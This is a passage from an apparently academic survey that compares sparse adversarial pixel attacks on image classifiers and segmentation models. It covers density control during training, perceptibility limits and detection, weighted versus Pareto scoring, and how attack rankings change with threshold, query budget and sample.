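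The generators gain much more from a looser limit than the gradient-based attacks do. When the limit rises from 10% to 12%, GPG gains 5.6 points and PGD0 gains 0.8. GPG would probably overtake the two leading gradient-based attacks at a slightly higher limit, so the result at 10% doesn't show that gradient-based attacks transfer better in general.

### Steering the density during training

Song and Jung's main proposal, Density Feedback Control (DFC), adjusts $\lambda$ after every pass through the training data. If the generator has changed a mean fraction $\rho$ of the pixels during the pass and the target is $\rho^*$, the relative error is $e=(\rho-\rho^*)/\rho^*$. DFC then moves the coefficient by

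$$\text{step}=\kappa e+(1-c)\times\text{previous step},$$

but never lets it fall below zero. A density above the target raises the coefficient and one below it lowers it. The constant $\kappa$ sets the size of the adjustments, and $c$ determines how quickly earlier ones fade. Suppose $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ are both 0.0001, $c=0.5$ and the density is 15%. The error is 0.5, so $\lambda$ rises to 0.00015. If the density then drops to 8%, the error is −0.2, but half of the last adjustment carries over, and $\lambda$ still rises slightly, to 0.000155. That is why the density can undershoot. In the GPG run with $c=0.5$, it fell to between 4% and 5% before it recovered and ended at 10.8%.

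With $c=0.5$, the mean density of all three attacks ended within one percentage point of the target. The method still needs some tuning. With $c=0.25$, GPG ended at a mean density of 12.6%, and TSAA needed a lower starting coefficient because the default drove its density to zero.

| Attack | Mean density | Convolutional victims | Transformer victims | All ten, within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPG | 11.69% | 32.99% | 9.08% | 7.95% |
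| GPG with DFC | 10.82% | 42.09% | 13.45% | 13.74% |
| TSAA | 10.86% | 25.23% | 7.48% | 6.41% |
| TSAA with DFC | 9.99% | 40.83% | 12.65% | 15.72% |
| EGS-TSSA | 10.22% | 29.24% | 8.87% | 9.48% |
| EGS-TSSA with DFC | 10.89% | 29.54% | 8.47% | 8.96% |

GPG and TSAA improve considerably and again outperform the gradient-based attacks, even when the limit applies to each image. TSAA with DFC does better with a 10% limit than any gradient-based attack or unmodified generator does with a 12% limit.

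The averages over victims hide large differences, though. TSAA's success rate rose from 32.30% to 75.33% on WideResNet-50, a wider relative of the source model, and from 28.71% to 59.13% on DenseNet-161. Those two models account for about 94% of its gain on the convolutional networks. On Inception-v3 and VGG-16, both GPG and TSAA did slightly worse with DFC.

### Splitting the gain into density and success

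DFC could raise the success rate within 10% by bringing more images under the limit or by fooling the victims more often on the same images. To separate the two, Song and Jung let $b=1$ if the change to an image is within the limit and $s=1$ if it fools the victim, whether or not it is within the limit. (Otherwise, each is 0.) The success rate within the limit is then the average of $bs$ over all images. With $b$ and $s$ for the baseline and $b'$ and $s'$ for the DFC version, each image adds two parts to the difference between the rates:

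$$\text{density part}=\frac{(b'-b)(s'+s)}{2},\qquad \text{success part}=\frac{(s'-s)(b'+b)}{2}.$$

The density term and the success term are the averages of these parts over all images. Multiplying out the brackets and adding the two parts leaves $b's'-bs$, so the split is exact. Some cases for a single image show how it works:

| Baseline | With DFC | Density term | Success term |
|---|---|---|---|
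| Over the limit, fools the victim | Within the limit, fools the victim | +1 | 0 |
| Within the limit, fails | Within the limit, fools the victim | 0 | +1 |
| Over the limit, fails | Within the limit, fools the victim | +½ | +½ |
| Over the limit, fools the victim | Within the limit, fails | +½ | −½ |

For GPG, the density term is 2.60 points and the success term is 3.19, which together make up the gain of about 5.8 points. For TSAA, they are 3.79 and 5.52. DFC therefore improved success as well as moving images under the limit. On images where only the DFC version of GPG was within the limit, it changed fewer pixels than the baseline but still fooled the victims more often (29.84% versus 20.22%).

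The training record supports the same conclusion. On the eleventh of fifteen passes, GPG with DFC changed 9.9% of the pixels and succeeded on 27.1% of images, while the baseline changed 15.3% and succeeded on 23.2%. Adding random pixels to the DFC version's changes lowered its success rate slightly, so which pixels are changed probably matters more than how many.

For EGS-TSSA, by contrast, DFC lowered the success rate within the 10% limit by 0.53 points, of which the density term accounts for 0.51. The DFC version was denser than the baseline and had fewer images within the limit. Its success rose and fell with the number of pixels changed. With DFC, success fell from 24.31% to 17.79% on the images where only the DFC version was within the limit, and rose from 13.13% to 17.82% where only the baseline was. The success term is −0.01 because these opposite changes nearly cancel.

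Song and Jung attribute the lack of improvement to EGS-TSSA restricting the generator to important blocks, since DFC can change how many pixels the generator uses but not where it may put them. They tested this by taking changes from the later part of training, restoring the pixels the generator had just dropped, and lifting the restriction. The DFC version then succeeded on 25.36% of images and the baseline on 22.44%. With the restriction back in place, the rates were 16.74% for the DFC version and 17.19% for the baseline.

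The same split also helps explain why EGS-TSSA beats plain TSAA by 3.07 points within 10%. Most of that lead, 2.14 points, comes from the density term, because 48.9% of EGS-TSSA's changes happened to fall within the limit, compared with 37.4% of TSAA's.

From the published figures for TSAA, we can estimate that about 27% of images are within the 10% density limit both with and without DFC, 21% only with it, and 10% only without it. So with DFC about 48% are within the limit, and more than half exceed it even though the mean density is 9.99%. The victim models misclassify about 33% of the images within the limit and 21% of those over it, as one would expect if harder images need more changed pixels.

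The relative size of the two terms also depends on a convention. The formula weights each image that moves under the limit by the average of the two versions' success rates. If it used only the DFC version's rate, TSAA's density term would be about 5.1 points and its success term 4.2, which reverses their order. With the baseline's rate, they would be about 2.5 and 6.8. GPG's terms also change order when the DFC version's rate is used. Both terms stay positive either way, so DFC improved both density and success, but the reversals weaken the claim that success contributed more than density.

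The success term also does not hold the number of pixels constant, because the formula records only whether an image is within the limit. If the changed share of an image went from 3% to 9% and the attack began to work, the whole gain would be counted in the success term. The density term depends on where each training run ended. If the GPG baseline had finished at 10.8% instead of 11.7%, its density term would probably have been smaller.

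The success term also varies between victim models. GPG's success term is negative on four of the ten, while its density term is positive on all ten.

These results all come from one source model, one dataset and one target density, and the training record covers only one random seed of GPG. A density of 10% is about 5,000 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, a hundred times the usual ImageNet budget of 50 pixels. The generators might rank differently at densities near 0.5%, which He and colleagues used when colours could change freely.

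DFC controls only the mean density. Song and Jung suggest controlling an upper quantile instead, so that most images would stay within the limit. Keeping only the highest-scoring 10% of pixels in each image would enforce the limit directly, but this might work poorly with TSAA, because its training pushes the scores towards 0 or 1 and may leave little difference between the pixels it selects.

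## The case for measuring more than the number of pixels

Two attacks may each change 50 pixels of an ImageNet image in very different ways. One might slightly darken 50 scattered pixels among leaves, while the other turns a 50-pixel block of blue sky bright red. The attacks may also differ in how confident the model is in the wrong label, and in whether the wrong label persists when the image is compressed or given to another model. A thresholded success rate counts each as one success. People who find this too crude either add further limits to the attack or report other measures alongside the success rate.

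### Limits on how far each pixel may change

The simplest extra limit caps every colour change at the same amount. Croce and Hein found this unsatisfactory, because a change that disappears among leaves is still easy to see against a clear sky. Croce and Hein therefore let the cap depend on the image. For colour channel $j$ of pixel $i$, they compute the standard deviation over the pixel and its two horizontal neighbours, do the same vertically, and take the square root of the smaller value. The result, $\sigma_{ij}$, limits the new colour:

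$$y_{ij}=(1+\lambda_i\sigma_{ij})\,x_{ij},\qquad -\kappa\le\lambda_i\le\kappa.$$

If the colour is constant in either direction, $\sigma_{ij}$ is zero and the value can't change. This protects plain backgrounds and horizontal or vertical edges. All three channels share one $\lambda_i$, so the pixel changes mostly in brightness and roughly keeps its colour. Suppose a channel has the value 0.5 and standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.09 in the two directions. Then $\sigma_{ij}=0.2$, and with $\kappa=0.4$ the channel can move by at most 0.04, or about 10 on the scale from 0 to 255.

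One of their examples shows that a pixel count can be a poor predictor of visibility. An attack that can alter colours without limit changes 0.04% of the pixels, and the changes are plain to see. Another attack changes 2.7% under the $\sigma$ limit, almost 70 times as many pixels, but the changes are hard to find even in an enlarged view. When 2.7% of the pixels are changed under a uniform cap instead, the changes are visible again. This evidence comes from example images, not a test with viewers.

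The extra limit also affects which model looks robust. Croce and Hein tested five CIFAR-10 models on 500 images. The table gives the robust accuracy under the strongest attack of each kind.

| Training | 10 pixels, any colour | 100 pixels, $\sigma$ limit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.2% | 27.6% |
| Against L∞ attacks | 10.8% | 50.4% |
| Against L2 attacks | 13.8% | 53.2% |
| Against PGD0 | 46.0% | 34.6% |
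| Against σ-PGD | 5.6% | 62.8% |

The model trained against PGD0 ranks first in one column and fourth in the other, but its 46.0% may be far too high, because a PGD0-trained model did badly against Zhong and Liu's ensemble. The model trained against σ-PGD provides better evidence. It resists the less visible changes best but has almost no resistance when ten pixels can be changed to any colour.

Even this detailed limit doesn't determine how visible the changes are. Croce and Hein suggest that σ-PGD's changes are easier to spot than σ-CornerSearch's at the same $\kappa$ partly because σ-PGD sometimes pushes neighbouring pixels in opposite directions. Lowering $\kappa$ makes σ-PGD's changes harder to see but also lowers its success rate.

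### Why a combined limit needs its own table

Some papers on sparse attacks allow changes to 10% of the pixels, each by at most 10/255, as Song and Jung do. Others allow changes to 0.1% of the pixels without any limit on colour. On a 224 by 224 image, these rules permit the following:

| | 10% of pixels, at most 10/255 each | 0.1% of pixels, any colour |
|---|---|---|
| Most pixels changed | 5,017 | 50 |
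| Largest change to one colour value | 0.039 | 1 |
| Largest sum of absolute changes | 590 | 150 |
| Largest Euclidean distance | 4.8 | 12.2 |

Neither rule is stricter than the other. The first permits about four times the total change, and the second permits two and a half times the Euclidean distance. Only the second allows an attack to turn one black pixel white, and only the first allows it to dim a thousand pixels slightly. Success under one rule therefore does not show that the attack could succeed under the other. If a table lists two attacks with success rates of 40% and 60%, and they follow different rules, the gap may come entirely from the rules.

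When one rule allows every change that another allows, the best possible attack under the looser rule succeeds at least as often. For example, an attack that can change 200 pixels to any colour can also make small changes to 200 pixels, so capping the size of the changes cannot raise the best possible success rate. On ImageNet, GreedyFool succeeds within 200 pixels on 94.60% of images with no cap, 88.28% with a cap of 100/255, and 47.20% with a cap of 10/255.

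The results of Dong and colleagues show that the number of small changes needed to match one large change depends on the attack. Moving from 1,000 pixels capped at 10/255 to 100 pixels without the cap lowers the success rate of GreedyFool by 2.7 points (from 85.57% to 82.87%) and that of SparseFool by 9.2 points, but raises that of their version of σ-PGD by 19.7 points.

*GreedyPixel* (2025) tests its attack separately under a magnitude limit and a pixel limit. The first setting lets every pixel change by up to 4/255, and the second lets the attack change 10 pixels on CIFAR-10 or 50 on ImageNet. The paper also examined 1,000 successful images from AutoAttack, a dense ensemble attack, and found that 70.43% of the changes were exactly at the 4/255 limit. Attacks thus tend to use up a magnitude limit, just as Sparse-RS uses up its pixel budget.

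### Choosing pixels that are harder to detect

In GreedyFool, Dong and colleagues train a generator to assign each pixel a distortion value between 0 and 1, with lower values where changes are harder to notice. The generator is trained against a second network, which is trained to distinguish altered images from clean ones. The attack ignores the 30% of pixels with the highest distortion values, gives full weight to the 25% with the lowest, and gives intermediate weights to the rest. It then multiplies the weights by the gradient and changes the pixels with the largest products.

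With a cap of 10/255 on ImageNet, this map makes the attack worse by pixel count but harder for a classifier to detect. The median count rises 38%, from 161 to 222.5 pixels. A classifier that Dong and colleagues trained to separate altered from clean images is right 67.90% of the time with the map and 75.35% without it, where guessing would give 50%.

| Largest colour change | Median pixels | Accuracy of trained classifier | Detection rate of SRM |
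|---|---|---|---|
| 255 | 27 | 94.02% | 61.54% |
| 10 | 222.5 | 67.90% | 54.00% |
| 5 | 472 | 59.78% | 54.32% |
| 2.5 | 1,121 | 50.00% | 57.24% |

SRM is a detector from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. The two detectors rank the last three rows differently. The trained classifier catches the 1,121-pixel version least often, while SRM catches it slightly more often than the others. Neither detector is a good substitute for a human viewer. Dong and colleagues remark that SparseFool's unlimited changes are obvious to a person, yet SRM catches only 74.36% of them. It catches 99.42% of the images from a dense attack that changes each colour value by one step out of 255, which hardly anyone would see.

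The learned map also requires a trained network, which the $\sigma$ limit does not. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Dong and colleagues objected that this network must be trained on the same dataset that the attack is tested on.

### Minimising the count and the magnitude together

In *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation* (CVPR 2023), Williams and Li object that Sparse-RS visibly distorts images because it doesn't limit the size of its changes. Their score-based attack, SA-MOO, tries to reduce both the number of changed pixels and the Euclidean size of the change while searching for a misclassification.

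It restricts every change $\delta$ to a colour value to −1, 0 or 1. The squared Euclidean length of the perturbation then equals the number of nonzero entries, so reducing one reduces the other. This simplifies the search, but it also means that the attack can't choose many faint changes over a few strong ones. It compares two candidates by these rules:

1. A candidate that fools the model beats one that doesn't.
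2. If both fool the model, the smaller Euclidean length wins.
3. If neither does, the lower loss wins.

Williams and Li ran each attack on 1,000 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images with up to 1,000 queries. The table shows the untargeted results on one adversarially trained model. (The paper's caption seems to swap the targeted and untargeted results, judging by the text and the other tables.) SSIM, or structural similarity, compares the luminance, contrast and structure of two images, and a score of 1 means they are identical.

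| Attack | Success | Mean pixels | Reported L2 | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-MOO | 84.4% | 15.0 | 8.00 | 0.95 |
| Sparse-RS, adapted | 83.5% | 21.1 | 14.33 | 0.92 |
| SAPF | 49.2% | 57.8 | 9.94 | 0.93 |
| Homotopy | 23.2% | 73.3 | 4.16 | 0.95 |
| GreedyFool | 16.5% | 1,000.0 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

The first two rows are the paper's best evidence for reporting more than the success rate. At a budget of 24 pixels, the success rates of SA-MOO and the adapted Sparse-RS differ by nine images in a thousand, but SA-MOO changes 29% fewer pixels and leaves the image closer to the original. Both attacks use the same three rules, so the difference comes from how they search.

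Other parts of the table should be read with caution. The L2 column can't hold ordinary Euclidean distances for pixel values between 0 and 1, because changing 24 pixels moves an image by at most $\sqrt{72}\approx 8.5$. The values may be squared distances. GreedyFool's result is also odd, because it changes nearly all 1,024 pixels here, whereas Dong and colleagues report a median of 4 on a normally trained CIFAR-10 model. An adversarially trained model is harder to fool, but a poor configuration seems more likely to explain such a large gap.

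As with a median over successes, Homotopy's changes may be small partly because it broke only the easiest quarter of the set. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) avoids this problem when it tests a cap on individual changes in attacks with a limited total change. It compares image quality only on images that the attack breaks both with and without the cap, so a difference can't come from which images were broken.

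### What image metrics and viewers can add

An image metric is cheaper than a panel of viewers, but the common ones measure different things. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends only on the average squared change, and the mean absolute error only on the average absolute change. Both ignore where the changed pixels are, so 50 red pixels get the same score whether they are scattered or in a block. The two metrics can also rank the same changes in opposite order. If the attacker makes the largest change each rule in the earlier comparison allows, the 50-pixel change has the worse PSNR (30 decibels against 38, where higher is better) but the better mean absolute error (0.001 against 0.004).

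SSIM and LPIPS are sensitive to how the changed pixels are arranged. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of adversarial attacks, describes LPIPS as a distance that is computed with a deep neural network and matches human vision better than traditional metrics do. It adds that computed metrics don't always match people's judgments.

*XSPA* (2026) tests the effect of layout directly, in attacks on vision-language models. At a matched budget, it compares changing pixels along an X shape with changing the pixels that matter most to the model. On 300 images, the X shape has better SSIM (0.973 against 0.961) and LPIPS (0.065 against 0.086, where lower is better), but the other layout has better PSNR and mean absolute error. The paper calls this evidence mixed and doesn't claim that its changes are imperceptible.

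An attack's rules can also specify how the changed pixels are arranged. *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* (2024) treats changing scattered pixels and changing adjoining pixels as separate attacks. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) has versions for single colour values, pixels and groups of pixels, with an optional limit on the size of each change.

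Recent human studies tested other kinds of attack. In *IAP* (2025), 28 participants with a machine-learning background were shown pairs of clean and altered images, and identified the altered one 4.2% of the time for a patch designed to be invisible and 94.5% of the time for a rival patch. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tested noise spread over photographs of faces. Its 26 volunteers did no better than chance when the noise was limited to 4/255, but picked the altered image 60.8% of the time at 8/255. So changes of 10/255 may be visible, although they may be harder to see on a tenth of the pixels than on all of them.

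There seems to be no comparable study of scattered-pixel attacks. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing attacks with no limit on the size of the change, has a design that would suit such a study. Each participant rates 106 images, some real and some altered, on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real", with checks for inattention. Participants judge each image by itself, which is closer to how someone would encounter an attack in practice than a side-by-side comparison.

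### Firm errors and saved files

GreedyFool has a setting for the margin by which the model must be wrong, and He and colleagues increased it for their transfer tests. Dong and colleagues call this setting $\kappa$ (a different $\kappa$ from the one in the $\sigma$ limit) and measure it in the model's raw scores.

Raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 6 in an attack on a DenseNet raises the median number of changed pixels from 32 to 97. The attack fools the DenseNet on every image at both settings, but its success rate on a VGG16 that was not used to create the attack rises from 23.33% to 48.00%. If only attacks that change at most 0.1% of the pixels count as successes, the success rate on the DenseNet falls from above 50% to below 50%, even though the attack transfers better to the VGG16.

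Saving the image can also undo an attack. Dong and colleagues point out that some changes made by Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack are smaller than one step on the scale from 0 to 255, so they vanish when pixel values are rounded to whole numbers. A change from black to white survives this rounding. Lossy compression such as JPEG might do more damage to isolated bright pixels, because it discards fine detail, but the main experiments on σ-PGD, GreedyFool and SA-MOO don't test this.

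### When the output is a map of labels

A segmentation model labels every pixel of a scene as road, car, person and so on, so an attack can succeed on part of the image. To use Pointwise and SparseEvo here, *SegPAR* defines a success ratio, the share of pixels whose predicted label changes:

$$SR(x,\hat x)=\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{i,j}\mathbf{1}\big[f(\hat x)_{ij}\neq f(x)_{ij}\big],$$

where $W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the image. An attack counts as successful if this ratio reaches a second threshold, $\theta$. If it changes 3% of the pixels and relabels 40% of the scene, it succeeds with a 5% pixel threshold and $\theta=30\%$, but not with $\theta=50\%$. A success rate now needs both numbers beside it. A very low $\theta$ would mean little, since an attack that changes 5% of the pixels might reach 5% just by altering the labels of those pixels.

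The ratio also counts all pixels equally. If a pedestrian covers 1% of a street scene, an attack that makes the model label the pedestrian as road has a success ratio of only 1%. SegPAR avoids the second threshold in its final comparison by reporting the mean intersection over union (MIoU). For each class, MIoU divides the area where the prediction and the truth agree by the area that either one covers. It then averages the results over the classes, so small classes count as much as large ones.

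The comparison uses 100 images per dataset and up to 1,000 queries. For Pointwise and SparseEvo, the experimenters try several values of $\theta$ and keep the run whose perturbed fraction is closest to 5%. These are the results for one model, PSPNet, on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, where its MIoU is 0.793 without an attack:

| Attack | MIoU under attack | Mean perturbed fraction | Mean queries |
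|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 0.391 | 5.78% | 996 |
| SparseEvo | 0.246 | 4.50% | 987 |
| RFPAR | 0.153 | 4.61% | 991 |
| SegPAR | 0.057 | 3.53% | 919 |

SegPAR is best in every column, so ranking it first doesn't require weighing a lower MIoU against the number of pixels changed. Other comparisons do. On the ADE20K dataset, SparseEvo lowers the same model's MIoU slightly more than RFPAR does (to 0.139 against 0.143) but changes more pixels (5.54% against 4.36%). It also isn't always possible to match the attacks at 5% of pixels. On one adversarially trained model, the Pointwise run closest to that level changes 25.56%.

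### Whether the attacker has to hide

Williams and Li call Sparse-RS's effectiveness "questionable" because of its visible distortion, but visible distortion makes an attack less effective only if someone looks at the image and can act on what they see. Dirt on a camera lens, a sticker on a road sign or a dead pixel in a sensor can cause an error even when it is visible. A person usually still recognises the object behind 50 bright pixels, so the model's answer is wrong whether or not the pixels are easy to spot.

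Requiring attacks to be invisible can also make a model look safer than it is. In Croce and Hein's test, the normally trained model did far better against attacks that changed 100 pixels under the $\sigma$ limit than against attacks that could change ten pixels to any colour. Reporting only the first result would mislead anyone whose attackers have no reason to hide. The pixel count is a poor measure of stealth, but supporters of a fixed budget use it to describe what the attacker can do.

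Extra measures also add settings to choose. The $\sigma$ limit needs a value of $\kappa$, and GreedyFool's map needs two cut-offs. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026), which isn't about sparse attacks, shows how much freedom such settings can give an experimenter. It uses a different weight for each of seven attack variants, from 0.25 to 3.9, and picks the weight that gives the best image-quality scores on the same 1,000 images it uses for evaluation. Choosing the weights on separate images would make the test fairer.

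### One weighted score or a set of unbeaten results

The four versions of GreedyFool illustrate the effect of a weight. They all fool the model on every image, so they differ only in pixel count and detection. Suppose each version's score is its median number of pixels plus $w$ times the percentage points by which the trained classifier does better than guessing, and the lowest score is best.

| Version | $w=1$ | $w=10$ | $w=50$ | $w=100$ |
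|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 pixels | **71** | 467 | 2,228 | 4,429 |
| 222.5 pixels | 240 | **402** | 1,118 | 2,013 |
| 472 pixels | 482 | 570 | **961** | 1,450 |
| 1,121 pixels | 1,121 | 1,121 | 1,121 | **1,121** |

Each version scores best under some weight, and the data don't determine which weight is right. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), a paper on what artificial visual systems respond to, notes that weighted sums often need fine-tuning to keep one aim from dominating.

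The alternative, which needs no weight, is a Pareto front, the set of results that no other result beats. One result beats another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. All four versions of GreedyFool are on the front for pixel count and detection. SparseFool is not, because GreedyFool changes fewer pixels and is harder to detect, both with and without the 10/255 cap.

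A weakness of Pareto fronts is that an attack can stay on one by being best at a single measure. In Williams and Li's table, GreedyFool stays on the front because of its SSIM of 0.99, although it fails on more than four images in five. An attack that changes nothing would also be on the front, with zero pixels changed and a perfect SSIM. The same weakness probably explains why SA-MOO's targeted success fell from 44.2% to 8.6% when Williams and Li replaced its three rules with ordinary Pareto comparison. Under those rules, fooling the model comes first and one of two candidates almost always wins, so despite its name SA-MOO doesn't search for a true front.

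Another option is to limit one measure and optimise the other. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026), which looks for a single change that works on many images, sets out both a Pareto version of its problem and a version that maximises attack strength within limits on each pixel's change. The same approach works for GreedyFool. If the trained classifier may be right at most 70% of the time, the sparsest acceptable version changes 222.5 pixels. Lowering the limit to 60% raises that number to 472. The limit is still a choice, but it is easier to defend than a weight because it describes a detector that the attacker has to get past.

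## Does the better attack change with the threshold, the query limit or the sample?

Zhou and colleagues published RLGPA's success rates at several thresholds and query limits, which makes it a useful case for checking whether a ranking of attacks holds. They compared it with SparseEvo and Pointwise, two other decision-based attacks, on a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 and on a ResNet50 and a vision transformer (ViT) for ImageNet. For each attack mode, targeted and untargeted, they used 100 CIFAR-10 images and 200 ImageNet images. The thresholds are fractions of colour values, the unit RLGPA uses.

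Their two main tables contain 24 pairs of success rates for RLGPA and SparseEvo. RLGPA is ahead in 22, though its lead varies a lot, and far behind in the other two.

### Different thresholds

These are the success rates for targeted attacks on the ResNet50 with 20,000 queries:

| Threshold | RLGPA | SparseEvo | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 3.0 points |
| 0.5% | 75.5% | 29.0% | 46.5 points |
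| 1% | 88.5% | 71.5% | 17.0 points |

At 0.1% both attacks almost always fail, and at 1% both usually succeed, so RLGPA's lead can't be as large at either threshold as it is at 0.5%. RLGPA's median is 0.34% and SparseEvo's is 0.70%, so at any threshold between them RLGPA succeeds on at least half of the images and SparseEvo on at most half. Any of the three differences in the table is a fair answer to how much better RLGPA is.

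Which attack does better can also change. In untargeted attacks on the ViT with 2,000 queries, RLGPA leads by 32.5% to 27.0% at a threshold of 0.1%, but SparseEvo leads by 74.0% to 51.5% at 0.5%. With 5,000 queries, RLGPA leads at both thresholds, by 63.0% to 30.0% at 0.1% and by 98.0% to 93.0% at 0.5%. The network matters too, since on the ResNet50 RLGPA leads by 92.0% to 68.5% with 2,000 queries and a threshold of 0.5%, where SparseEvo leads on the ViT.

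The ranking of fixed-budget attacks can also change with the pixel budget. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tests Sparse-RS and the projected version of Sparse-PGD on 1,000 ImageNet images at three pixel budgets, with a separate run for each. The table gives robust accuracy, so the stronger attack in each pair has the lower number.

| ImageNet model | Sparse-RS, $k=20$ | Sparse-PGD, $k=20$ | Sparse-RS, $k=50$ | Sparse-PGD, $k=50$ | Sparse-RS, $k=100$ | Sparse-PGD, $k=100$ |
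|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | **20.0%** | 23.9% | 5.3% | **3.7%** | 1.7% | **0.3%** |
| Salman ResNet-18 | **12.7%** | 14.4% | 6.5% | **5.3%** | 4.1% | **1.3%** |
| Salman ResNet-50 | **19.8%** | 27.2% | **9.5%** | 10.5% | 5.7% | **4.5%** |
| Wong ResNet-50 | **17.9%** | 21.4% | **9.3%** | 10.6% | 6.8% | **4.8%** |
| XCiT | 51.2% | **48.0%** | 40.3% | **30.5%** | 34.0% | **15.9%** |

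On all four convolutional networks, Sparse-RS is stronger at 20 pixels and Sparse-PGD is stronger at 100. Some of the gaps are only about ten images, but the same switch on four models is unlikely to be chance, even though the models share test images. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the attack that is stronger at the smallest budget is also stronger at the largest on each of four models tested at several budgets (up to 10 pixels on the standard network and up to 30 on the others).

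In the same paper, the better of two white-box attacks on the standard CIFAR-10 network changes between budgets of 5 and 10 pixels, although both budgets are at most 1% of the image. With 5 pixels, PGD0 leaves 23.5% of 2,000 images unbroken and sigma-zero leaves 26.7%. With 10 pixels, sigma-zero is the better attack, leaving 3.2% unbroken compared with 6.2% for PGD0.

### Different query limits

The largest reversal in RLGPA's results comes from the query limit. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 at a threshold of 5%, SparseEvo has the higher success rate with 1,000 queries (90% to RLGPA's 24%), but RLGPA has the higher rate with 2,000 (99% to 95%). SparseEvo also has the lower median at 1,000 queries (2.10% to 8.69%), and RLGPA has the lower median at 2,000 (0.85% to 1.81%).

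Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that RLGPA is weaker at half the query limit, and link this to its learning from one image to the next. They also write that its lead "does not depend on a single operating point" and that it leads at low thresholds at all query limits. The first claim holds at the full query limit, where RLGPA is ahead in every published pair. The second is hard to reconcile with the medians at 1,000 queries. At that limit and a threshold of 2.1%, SparseEvo must have succeeded on at least half of the images, and RLGPA on at most 24%.

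RLGPA's small steps are probably part of the reason. Each group usually contains about 0.2% of the colour values that are still changed, and at most about 0.4%, and RLGPA rebuilds the groups after at most 32 queries. From a starting photograph that differs from the original in all 3,072 values, getting down to 5% takes about 580 queries with the largest groups and about 1,060 with the usual ones, even if every restoration keeps the misclassification. A limit of 1,000 queries therefore leaves little room for failed attempts. In the settings that Vo and colleagues published for this task, SparseEvo's mutation step alone resets 1% of a candidate's changed pixels in each query.

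An experiment by Vo and colleagues shows the effect of step size more directly. They modified Pointwise to try resetting several colour values per query instead of one, and tested it in targeted attacks on 100 pairs of ImageNet images. The table gives the mean perturbed fraction, with the best version of Pointwise at each limit in bold.

| Values per query | 2,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
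|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.94 | **0.35** |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 32 | 0.95 | **0.54** | 0.42 |
| 64 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| 128 | **0.77** | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The order at 20,000 queries is the reverse of the order at 2,000, because large groups help early and hurt later, as they do for RLGPA. SparseEvo beats all five versions at each of these limits, with means of 0.46, 0.08 and 0.01, so its lead over Pointwise in this test doesn't depend on the limit.

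A smaller advantage can also disappear as the search continues. GRS0, an earlier version of the gradient-guided search in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, leads Sparse-RS early in its ImageNet runs at 50 pixels but slows later. After 10,000 steps it is slightly behind on two of the five models (10.0% against 9.5%, and 9.5% against 9.3%).

Success rates also depend on whether the experimenter limits optimisation steps or time. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, points out that papers on transfer attacks usually give each attack the same number of steps, though an attacker is more likely to have a fixed amount of time. When the survey gave each attack the same amount of time instead, some could run for more steps and reached higher success rates.

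### When the median and the success rate disagree

In untargeted attacks on the ImageNet ResNet50 with 5,000 queries, Pointwise looks better than SparseEvo by median sparsity (0.16% against 0.23%, where lower is better) but worse by success rate at a 1% threshold (80.0% against 87.5%).

Pointwise can have the lower median while SparseEvo has the higher success rate at 1%, because the median depends on the middle of the distribution and the success rate depends on how many images are above 1%. Suppose attack A needs 2, 3, 4, 60 and 80 pixels on five images, and attack B needs 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. A has the lower median, 4 pixels against 8, but with a limit of 10 pixels A succeeds on three images and B on all five. In the real test, 40 of the 200 images were above 1% for Pointwise and 25 were for SparseEvo. The two success-rate curves must cross somewhere between 0.23% and 1%.

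Pointwise's one-value steps may explain its long tail, since 5,000 queries can restore at most 3.3% of the colour values in an ImageNet image. If the starting noise has to change more than 4.3% of them to fool the model, Pointwise can't get below 1% in time. On easier images it needs far fewer queries. (This assumes the original version of Pointwise, and the one that Zhou and colleagues ran may differ.)

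The mean can give another answer again. In a separate test on 100 CIFAR-10 images, Zhou and colleagues compared RLGPA's learned choice of groups with a fixed schedule:

| | Success at 1% | Median count | Mean count | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned choice | **59%** | **24.5** | 35.6 | 67.0 |
| Fixed schedule | 50% | 30.5 | **33.5** | **57.1** |

The counts are numbers of changed colour values. The learned version does better on typical images, while the fixed schedule does better on the hardest ones. A paired test found no significant difference between them ($p=0.11$), so neither pattern is well established with 100 images.

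### The same two attacks in two papers

Vo and colleagues also compared SparseEvo with Pointwise in untargeted attacks, using the same datasets, query limits and types of ResNet. By their medians, the two attacks rank in the opposite order.

| Untargeted test | Attack | Median in Vo and colleagues | Median in Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 500 queries | SparseEvo | 0.49% | 2.15% |
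| CIFAR-10, 500 queries | Pointwise | 0.78% | 0.59% |
| ImageNet, 5,000 queries | SparseEvo | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| ImageNet, 5,000 queries | Pointwise | 0.12% | 0.16% |

SparseEvo's median on CIFAR-10 is more than four times as high in the later paper. The unit of counting can't explain this, because a fraction of colour values is never larger than the corresponding fraction of pixels. A different sample of images probably can't explain all of it either. If the true median were 5 pixels, a sample of 100 images would be likely to have a median of 22 only if roughly two in five of all images needed 22 pixels or more.

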